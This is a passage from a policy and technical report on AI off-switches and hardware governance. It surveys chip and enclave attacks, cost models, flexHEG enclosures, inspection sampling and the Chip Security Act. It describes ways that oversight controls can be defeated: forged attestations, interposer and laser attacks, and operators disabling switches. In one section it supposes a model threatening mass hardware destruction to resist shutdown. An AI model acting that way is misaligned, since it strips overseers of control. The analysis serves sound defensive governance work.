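- Aedan Cullen interrupted the power to one pin while the chip was reading its own security settings. The chip misread them and allowed debugging, the kind of access engineers use to inspect a running processor.
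- Marius Muench disturbed the supply voltage so that the chip skipped an instruction and ran unapproved code. It took Muench several months, with many dead ends.
- Kévin Courdesses built a laser system on a limited budget and used it to defeat the check on the software's signature.
- A team at the security company IOActive imaged the memory with an ion beam. It could read the cells only in pairs, which Raspberry Pi counted as almost demonstrating the attack.

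IOActive targeted antifuse memory, which stores bits by permanently altering tiny insulating layers. Manufacturers had long marketed it as especially hard to read. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, the IOActive team (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) say their results disprove that claim.

*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by the entrants and a researcher at Hextree, adds an attack that Hextree found while testing the chip for Raspberry Pi. Each of the five attacks needs a different setup. Two also require irreversible changes that may destroy the chip, so an attacker with only one device could lose the secret.

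Raspberry Pi was unusually open about the flaws. It published them, including two it had no remedy for at the time, and said it had overestimated its glitch detectors and the cost and complexity of a laser attack. A later revision of the chip, A4, strengthened the startup code against faults.

Plin's attack, published in November 2026, defeated the A4. The chip stores its "debugging disabled" setting in eight copies and applies it if at least three are intact. While the chip is running, though, a single register with no such redundancy can override the setting, and Plin used a laser to change that register. Finding where to aim took five imaging comparisons of about 11 hours each, or about 55 hours in total. After calibration, the attack restored debugging in as little as five seconds and then recovered a test secret. The laser also set the register's lock bits, so the chip's software could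 not turn debugging off again until a reset.

The protected setting was intact throughout. An off-switch could fail in the same way if it stored the order to stop in eight copies but acted on one unprotected bit.

The second challenge opened in July 2025 and tested Raspberry Pi's version of AES, a standard cipher, against power analysis. The code was meant to reveal nothing through its power use. After almost six months without a winner, the company made the task easier by removing one defense, the random ordering of memory accesses (Raspberry Pi, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026).

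Tattikota and Immler (2026) report in *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* that they recovered the key from this easier version. They needed measurements of about 1.1 million encryptions, which would take a little over five hours at their equipment's rate of about 59 per second. But the whole project lasted from August 2026 until publication in November and included many attempts to get clean measurements. They expect the attack to work on the full version with some extra processing but have not yet shown this.

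The researchers did not enter the challenge officially because they objected to terms that would have made them hand over all their software. They suggest the single prize may explain why the challenge attracted so little interest. If so, the long wait for a winner was weaker evidence of the cipher's strength than it seemed.

The RP2350 is a general-purpose chip without security certification, and nobody sells it as an HSM. These results are good evidence about ordinary chips, which an inexpensive off-switch might well use, but weak evidence about a module with a tamper-sensing mesh, such as the 4758, whose enclosure the Cambridge group never defeated.

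### Tapping the memory of protected servers

Confidential computing lets customers use a cloud company's servers without exposing their data to the company. The processor runs the customer's program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts the program's memory. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement to the customer that the program is running on genuine protected hardware. Intel's TEEs are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

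In the fall of 2025, researchers published three attacks on these systems. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, defeated both SGX and SEV-SNP with a board that cost less than 50 euros. The board passes signals through unchanged until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects requests for protected memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker needs brief access to the server's motherboard, which maintenance staff have. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace. In 2024, the same researchers broke AMD's protection with $10 of equipment in an attack called BadRAM, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD then issued software fixes, which Battering RAM bypassed.

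WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue, reads memory traffic without altering it. Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, reports that it extracted cryptographic keys from SGX this way. The boards for WireTap and Battering RAM cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

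Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the WireTap attack to DDR5, the current type of memory. They built their setup for under $1,000 from secondhand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They exploited the processor's deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data written to the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the data but can recognize repetitions, which was enough to work out one of Intel's attestation keys from a machine with Intel's fully trusted status.

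With that key, the researchers could sign false attestations for any computer. They ran programs on an unprotected GPU and still passed Nvidia's confidential-computing check by presenting an attestation from a different machine. An inspector who relied on attestations to learn what a data center was running could be completely deceived.

This weakness came from a deliberate trade-off. Earlier SGX processors, for personal computers, had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up some of the guarantees to protect a terabyte on servers, about 2,000 times as much. Intel has told the researchers that a microcode update, the usual way of correcting a processor after sale, cannot fix the weakness on current chips.

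According to Wombatech (2025), the attack takes three minutes and requires the attacker to open the server and control its operating system. An outside thief would struggle to do both, but the server's owner already can.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, and Wombatech complains that none of the three companies states this exclusion prominently.

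That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a company it trusts to guard them. But Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks that let anyone join from anywhere and relied on TEEs because the operators were untrusted. An off-switch that has to work against a data center's owner could not depend on the owner to guard it either. Some networks have since started checking that a machine is in a secure location, which makes them depend on guards again.

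### The recorded costs

The dates below are those of publication or disclosure, except that the smartcard entry gives the year of the price.

| Date | Target | Access | Equipment, money or time | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Microchip | Exposed chip | Flashgun and laboratory microscope | Faults in chosen transistors | *Tamper Resistance* |
| 2016 | Memory of a security chip | Specially prepared chip | Recent electron microscope | Nearly error-free copy | *Tamper Resistance* |
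| 2019 | Intel SGX | Server's memory connection | About $170,000 | Pattern of memory use revealed | Chuang and colleagues |
| 2020 | Smartcard with 100,000 gates | Sample cards | $30,000 | Simulator of the chip | *Tamper Resistance* |
| 2024 | AMD's TEE (BadRAM) | Server's memory | $10 | Protection broken | SecurityWeek |
| Jan. 2025 | RP2350, first challenge | Chip in hand | Several months for one winner | Stored secret read | Raspberry Pi |
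| Sept. 2025 | Intel and AMD TEEs (Battering RAM) | Motherboard | Under 50 euros | Protected memory exposed | KU Leuven |
| Oct. 2025 | Intel SGX (WireTap) | Server's memory connection | Up to $1,000 | Keys extracted | Keysight |
| Oct. 2025 | Intel and AMD TEEs (TEE.fail) | Memory connection and operating system | Under $1,000; three minutes | Attestations forged | Chuang and colleagues |
| Nov. 2026 | Revised RP2350 | Debug port and exposed back of chip | About $250,000; five seconds after calibration | Test secret read | Plin |
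| Nov. 2026 | RP2350, second challenge | Modified board, chosen inputs | Laboratory oscilloscope; about five hours of measurement | Cipher key recovered | Tattikota and Immler |

Lee, Jung and colleagues described the 2019 attack in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* and judged its cost manageable for a strongly motivated attacker. Chuang and colleagues call the $170,000 figure vastly overestimated. In six years, the cost of monitoring a server's memory bus fell by a factor of at least 170, mainly because someone tried using old equipment.

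### The first device and the next ten thousand

Most of these figures are the cost of breaking one device. Somebody who wants to unlock a whole data center also has to know what the next device will cost. If *F* is the first-break cost, *m* the per-device cost and *n* the number of devices, then

total cost = *F* + *n* × *m*.

The first-break cost *F* covers learning the design, buying equipment and ruining samples. The per-device cost *m* covers the work the attacker must repeat on every device, such as opening the case or attaching a probe. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula.

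| Design | *F* | *m* | One device | 10,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to study, separate secrets | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $10,001,000 |
| Hard to study, separate secrets | $500,000 | $5,000 | $505,000 | $50,500,000 |
| Hard to study, one shared secret | $500,000 | $10 | $500,010 | $600,000 |

An evaluator who tested one sample of each design would rank the hard design with a shared secret far above the easy one. But the shared-secret design becomes cheaper to defeat than the easy one from the 505th device onward, and for an attacker with 10,000 devices it is the cheapest of the three to defeat, at $60 each.

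A shared secret makes *m* small because an attacker who extracts it from one device can copy it for almost nothing and doesn't have to open the others. Pirates persisted in attacking pay-TV cards partly because many systems used one universal key, so breaking one card let them make any number of counterfeits. Breaking a bank card, by contrast, exposes only that customer's account. Chuang and colleagues found the same weakness as in pay-TV in Secret, a blockchain network valued at $57 million, whose machines all shared one master key. By extracting a key from a single machine, they obtained the master key and, with it, the whole network's confidential data.

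Separate secrets help much less if the attack is quick to repeat. Plin's search for the right spot counts mostly toward *F*, since other chips of the same revision should have the same layout. Exposing the back of each chip and aligning the laser would count toward *m*. Plin tested only one chip, so *m* is unknown. Petrie's off-switch for AI chips is designed to raise *m* directly by making the attacker defeat thousands of blocks in every chip.

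A tamper response that ruins the device raises *m* as well, and by more than it might seem. Suppose an accelerator is worth $20,000, each attempt to unlock it costs $1,000, and one attempt in four succeeds. On average the attacker pays for four attempts and loses three accelerators for each one unlocked:

4 × $1,000 + 3 × $20,000 = $64,000.

At that price, buying three new accelerators would be cheaper, if anyone will sell them. This protection works against an owner who needs the machines to run, but it does little against a thief who wants a shared key, because the thief needs to succeed only once and can accept the loss of the ruined devices.

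The owner does have one large advantage over a criminal who wants to tap 10,000 servers. The criminal would have to get into the buildings that house them, but the owner can put them all in one hall and have staff tap them one by one.

### What the figures leave out

A successful attack sets an upper limit on the equipment needed, but it doesn't show that less would fail. Plin used the equipment available, which cost $250,000, while Courdesses had attacked the earlier revision with a homemade laser. Raspberry Pi therefore can't use the $250,000 figure to work out how much its revision raised the price of an attack.

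The same figures usually exclude labor. At an illustrative $100 an hour, three months of full-time work (about 500 hours) costs $50,000, roughly a thousand times the price of the Battering RAM board. People who follow a published method avoid most of this expense, which is another reason to keep *F* and *m* separate.

Most published attacks are also ones that a university or small company could afford and was free to describe. Weingart noted in 2000 that the US government had worked on physical security for more than 25 years and that the results were still classified. Failed attempts are seldom published, so it is hard to tell from the literature how often a competent team gives up.

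Most of these costs are also based on human experts doing the work. Tattikota and Immler used Anthropic's Claude for major parts of theirs and write that AI "greatly amplifies an analyst's capabilities", but that people still had to supply the initial engineering, the critical insights and the direction, "at least for now". On simulated company networks, where attacks require no physical work on hardware, a model has carried out entire attacks at a median cost of $168.

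The cost of physical attacks will probably fall less evenly. Much of *F* comes from studying the design, planning measurements and analyzing the results, which is mostly computer work. Somebody still has to open each case and attach the probe, so *m* should fall more slowly. A design that relies on being hard to understand is therefore likely to lose its protection sooner than one that makes the attacker repeat delicate manual work on every device.

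## Applying these mechanisms to AI hardware

The owner of a data center has technicians, spare parts and years of access to the accelerators. A switch that has to work against such an owner needs some of the protection that HSMs and PALs have. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a system called flexHEG to provide it. The paper is Part II of a three-part study for ARIA, a British government research agency. FlexHEG has two main parts, a guarantee processor that checks what the accelerator is doing against agreed rules and a secure enclosure that reveals tampering or responds to it.

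FlexHEG is mainly meant to let AI developers make promises that others can check. Two governments might agree to limit the size of training runs, but neither would want the other's inspectors reading its code. The guarantee processor could check inside the machine that the developer had kept to the limit, then sign a certificate saying so. If the processor can also restrict the accelerator when the developer breaks a rule, it works as an off-switch.

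### A small processor beside a large one

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be small and simple enough for outsiders to audit. It needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and a way to check signatures, so that it accepts new rules only when enough of the designated parties have approved them. It would also help if the processor could spot-check an Nvidia Blackwell chip by repeating the work of one of its 192 computing units.

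In the more robust version, called an interlock, the processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. It can then watch or block the traffic even if the accelerator's own circuits aren't trusted. In existing machines, a promising place for the processor is the network interface controller, a replaceable part that connects accelerators to the rest of the cluster.

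How the processor would check a rule depends on how much the developer is willing to reveal. The simplest method is to take snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and store a short fingerprint of each. Later, the developer gives an auditor the full snapshots, the code and the training data. The auditor confirms that the snapshots match the fingerprints and that the code accounts for the changes in the model from one snapshot to the next. To avoid exposing the model to the auditor, the developer could instead declare each computation to the guarantee processor, which would verify the declaration immediately.

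*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 review, calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure. It contrasts the processor with Petrie's embedded off-switch, whose thousands of blocks provide redundancy but have no sealed boundary around them. The review favors a mixture in which regulators could adapt chips' existing performance counters where cloud companies cooperate, and reserve enclosed guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance.

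### Heat, cables and repairs

An HSM can sit in a block of epoxy because it does little computation and so gives off little heat. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. A rack of 72 would give off up to 86,400 watts, not counting other components.

If the enclosure passes between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it surrounds both, the heat has to get out through the wall. Petrie and Aarne offer options to explore for both air and liquid cooling. Air cooling needs openings, which could be filled with a metal foam that blocks any straight path inward and whose shape a radio sensor monitors. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe would cross the boundary.

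Fast connections are a second difficulty, because anything that leaves the enclosure needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so encrypting *B* bytes per second would use a fraction

*B* × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

of its capacity. For the connection to the wider network, at 128 gigabytes per second, that is 0.5%. For the links to neighboring accelerators, at 900 gigabytes per second, it is about 3%, and for the chip's own memory, at 3,000 gigabytes per second, about 11%. Dedicated circuits might lower these figures. They still favor a boundary that includes the memory, and they don't account for any delay that a guarantee processor adds to the traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* regards the performance cost of passing everything through such a processor as an open engineering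 question.

Repairs may be the hardest problem. For security, nobody should open the enclosure once it is closed, but accelerators fail. The table uses an annual failure rate of 2%, chosen only for illustration.

| Boundary | Chance of at least one failure in five years | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10% | Tampering probably takes advanced tools such as a focused ion beam | Must fit closely around each chip design |
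| Tray of 4 | 33% | Standard size | One breach exposes four accelerators |
| Rack of 72 | 99.9% | Quicker to design, standard size | About seven failures to tolerate |
| Building with 10,000 | Practically certain | No change to the accelerators | About 960 failures, and one breach may expose everything |

Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare accelerators and tolerating some failures. At the assumed rate, a sealed rack of 72 would still have at least 60 working after five years in about 98% of cases. An owner who needed 60 throughout would have to buy 72 at the start, 20% more. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne consider an extra cost of 1 to 2% acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level political support. But the spares would be useful until other accelerators failed, so the rack would lose only about 5% of its capacity on average over the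 five years.

Spares are also easier to use in some networks than in others. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, the accelerators communicate through central switches, which can route around a failed accelerator. Google arranges its TPU accelerators in a grid, where a single failure is harder to work around.

### Disabling the accelerator

Tamper evidence is enough to check claims about what a developer has already done, provided that somebody inspects the machines. Enforcing a promise about future use requires a tamper response, because an owner who has decided to break the promise openly won't care about a broken seal. The enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently before the owner reached the guarantee processor.

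Petrie and Aarne name three ways to disable an AI chip: a damaging voltage surge, a permanent change to one-time-programmable bits throughout the chip, and a small charge of nanothermite. They consider the surge a good option for existing accelerators. The programmable bits have to be part of the chip's design from the start, and the nanothermite is more experimental.

If the enclosure is built as a PUF, its key could decrypt the firmware, the low-level software that the chip needs to operate. But firmware is usually the same on every chip of a given model, so a single employee of the manufacturer could undo the protection for all of them by leaking an unencrypted copy.

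Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the level 4 modules sold by IBM and Private Machines, but they think states could probably defeat today's best enclosures. They can't say how much it would cost to defeat each additional device. Their view is much less confident than the 1987 claim that a national laboratory could not get past a PAL. Both could be right, because a warhead's designers did not have to let a kilowatt of heat and terabytes of data through the protective skin. But no public test supports either view, so major powers negotiating a treaty could not safely assume that an enclosure would hold.

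### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add guarantee hardware to all the leading accelerator designs. After a new generation launched, the old one would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. If it started in January 2027, it would finish displacing the older chips between late 2030 and late 2034.

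The second part of the estimate depends on companies continuing to install new computing power at the recent pace. If growth slows, older chips will remain useful for longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites another estimate, of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. That estimate supports the first only weakly, because it came from a team led by Aarne.

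Some proposed versions could be deployed sooner. Data centers could fit separately manufactured parts to existing accelerators, although an owner may find those easier to disconnect. A manufacturer could also release firmware that needs occasional authorization from a regulator. This requires no new hardware, but the firmware is only as secure as the chip it runs on.

There is little evidence from working devices. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed on-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations, as plausible but lacking a working prototype. The Princeton circuits from the same year worked in simulation, but the simulations tested the switch itself, not an enclosure around it.

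### Disable or inspect

The best argument for automatic disablement is that it acts without anyone's permission. A government that finds a broken seal may hesitate, argue about the evidence or discover that the inspectors can't get back in. During the delay, the owner may have weeks of unrestricted use. If the machines had disabled themselves, the owner would have gained nothing by breaking the agreement.

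*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for combining tamper evidence with inspection, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material. It distinguishes between commercial companies, well-funded groups and states as opponents, and it rejects absolute tamper-proofing as the standard, which fits the judgment that states can probably defeat the best enclosures. An inspection system doesn't have to stop every attack, because an owner would have to tamper with many machines to cheat on a useful scale.

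Suppose an owner has tampered with a fraction *f* of the accelerators, and an inspector who examines one of these notices the tampering with probability *d*. If the inspector examines *n* accelerators at random from a large number, the chance of noticing at least one is

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ.

If inspectors examine 50 of an owner's 10,000 accelerators and the seals reveal tampering only half the time, an owner who has tampered with 1,000 has a 92% chance of being caught. The chance falls to 22% for an owner who has tampered with 100, or 63% over four visits if the chances are independent. Even mediocre seals are therefore useful against large-scale cheating. Petrie and Aarne agree that although some older seals could be broken, doing this unnoticed across much of a data center would be difficult.

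Inspection also does less harm to owners who have done nothing wrong. A false alarm would lead only to a visit, whereas automatic disablement could leave them without the accelerator. But inspection is slow: a visit every three months might catch a six-month training run, but it would not stop a model from copying itself to another building in an afternoon. Which approach is better depends on whether the feared violation takes months or minutes, and on whether the owner would hide it or do it openly.

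### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia opposes both kinds of hardware control if they let someone else stop its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund page advocating for the bill of that name, quotes the company's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

The objection is serious because hospitals, banks and military systems would all have the same switch in their accelerators, and one stolen key or design error could let an enemy shut them all down at once. General Power rejected a destruct command for American missiles for much the same reason. Foreign customers may also avoid chips that the US government can turn off. Critics often cite the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, which the government abandoned after a fierce backlash.

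To address this objection, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design, letting outsiders compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips, and requiring several parties to approve any update. These measures answer the worry about a secret backdoor fairly well, but the worry about a shared flaw less well. Expiring permissions don't rely on a remote "off" signal that an attacker could forge, but an attacker who interrupted the renewals could still turn the chips off, only more slowly.

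Nvidia's view allows some off-switches. According to the same advocacy page, the company has said that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". A data center operator can therefore have a switch to stop its own models without provoking this dispute, which is about switches that must work even when the customer resists them.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

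The Chip Security Act is a bill before the US Congress to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances look good, although the final text had not yet appeared.

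Michigan congressman Huizenga offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) to the defense bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that every covered chip sent abroad have some means of verifying whether it has been illegally diverted. This could be periodic on-site audits, a reliable company's statement that all the chips are accounted for, or a location check by "ping".

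In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 kilometers of cable away. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the accuracy at roughly 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of 20 miles at best. Either accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but too coarse to distinguish neighboring buildings.

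The June text states that it does not direct the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) A smuggled chip would therefore keep running after failing its location check. The text also doesn't require physical changes to hardware for location checks, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

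Supporters sometimes overstate this clause. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause only keeps the Act from being a reason to require them, so a manufacturer could still add one. An earlier version of the bill would have had the department assess mechanisms that slow or disable a chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The June text drops that assessment but calls for an estimate of the cost of defeating the security mechanisms on a large scale. That estimate would help anyone designing an off-switch, because public figures for the cost per device are scarce.

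The industry objects even to location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says staff at Nvidia, an association member, privately told him they could track chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

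Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On November 30, the company said it would require smaller cloud providers outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia has not given a start date.

Another weakness is that owners may be able to predict the audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The June text uses the same word. An owner who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand, which would make the sampling calculation above worthless.

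### Copies of the weights

HSMs and PALs both protect something that exists in one place, or in a few places the owner knows. Stealing one warhead does not create another, and a bank can count its key backups. An AI model's weights, however, are a file that can be copied out of a building in minutes. Disabling every accelerator in that building does not affect a copy somewhere else.

The interlock partly solves this problem. It encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure, and the guarantee processor controls which other accelerators receive the keys, so a copy of the weights that got out would be unreadable without them. The same control could confine a training run to a fixed set of machines. But the interlock can't protect a model whose weights have already been outside in readable form, either because its developer published them or because somebody copied them before the hardware was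 in place.

If nearly all powerful accelerators had off-switches, people holding a stolen copy of a model would have few places to run it beyond the reach of a switch. This protection depends on older chips falling out of use, and it may weaken over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists more efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites among the main threats to this kind of control. A model that needs a guarded data center today may later run on unguarded machines.

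### Setting off the response on purpose

An AI system, or a person who wants to harm its owner, could cause a false alarm deliberately, whereas HSM designers usually treat false alarms as accidents. If a data center holds 10,000 accelerators worth $20,000 each, triggering a destructive response in all of them would destroy $200 million of equipment. A credible threat to do this might be enough to influence the owner. A model could use that threat to discourage its own shutdown, particularly if a copy of it would survive elsewhere.

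PALs have the same property, since too many wrong codes disable the weapon. That was tolerable because a disabled weapon is safe and each attempt affected only one weapon. An accelerator, however, may be doing work that people depend on, and thousands may share a network.

The obvious defense is to keep the sensors and the response out of reach of the accelerator's software, which the switch requires anyway. Halting the machines until an inspector arrives, the milder response to false alarms, would limit the damage further, reducing a $200 million threat to an interruption. It would also give up some protection against an owner who has unsupervised access to the machines.

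Several guarantee processors could also vote. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying them from different manufacturers, but warn that each extra one may be another opportunity for sabotage. Whether it is depends on the voting rule. Suppose there is an independent 1% chance that an attacker controls each of three processors. If any one of them can halt the accelerator, the attacker has about a 3% chance of being able to cause a halt. If two must agree, the chance falls to about 0.03%. But requiring two also makes it easier for an attacker to prevent a halt. That attacker needs all three processors under the first rule, a one-in-a-million chance, and only two under the second, a chance of about 0.03%.

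### Operators who depend on the system

Even if an AI system cannot reach its own off-switch, people who depend on the system may stop the switch from working. If a company earns most of its income from a model, or a hospital plans its operations with one, the staff have their own reasons to keep it running, without being persuaded that the model deserves to survive. They can disconnect a sensor, postpone a test or leave the switch permanently set to "allow".

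The enclosure responds to tampering in the same way whatever the person's motive, so a mesh that detects drilling by a thief also detects it by a loyal technician. Petrie and Aarne would also reduce the temptation to tamper by keeping false alarms rare and interfering little with developers' work. A switch that often stops the system for no good reason gives even careful staff an excuse to disable it.

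The enclosure doesn't help if the people who grant permission depend on the system. A regulator whose office relies on a model may keep renewing the model's license when it should stop. Sharing control among several organizations reduces this risk only if some of them can manage without the model. Weapons commanders faced a similar conflict, and the Minuteman dispute suggests what can happen when the people responsible for a lock worry more about delay than misuse.

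### Guards and circuit breakers

A company that wants to stop its own models may get more from ordinary measures than from a tamper-resistant enclosure. It can station guards at the doors, keep the controls on a separate network and install a breaker that cuts the power to a hall. Cutting the power works even if a model has already decrypted its weights, and the company doesn't need to know what the model is doing. Ten thousand accelerators drawing 1,200 watts each use 12 megawatts, so the company could also easily confirm from the electricity meter that they had stopped.

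Petrie and Aarne allow for this by treating the whole building as the largest possible enclosure, and they note that data centers already have cameras. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it is possible today to monitor power use roughly and to use the billing records that cloud companies already keep, which show which chips a customer used and for how long. Power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Software that also measures network and processor activity has recognized training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

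All of these measures rely on people who are willing to use them. The guards work for the company, which can tell them to stand aside. The company can also add generators behind the breaker or truck the accelerators to a site without one, though an enclosure would move with the accelerators.
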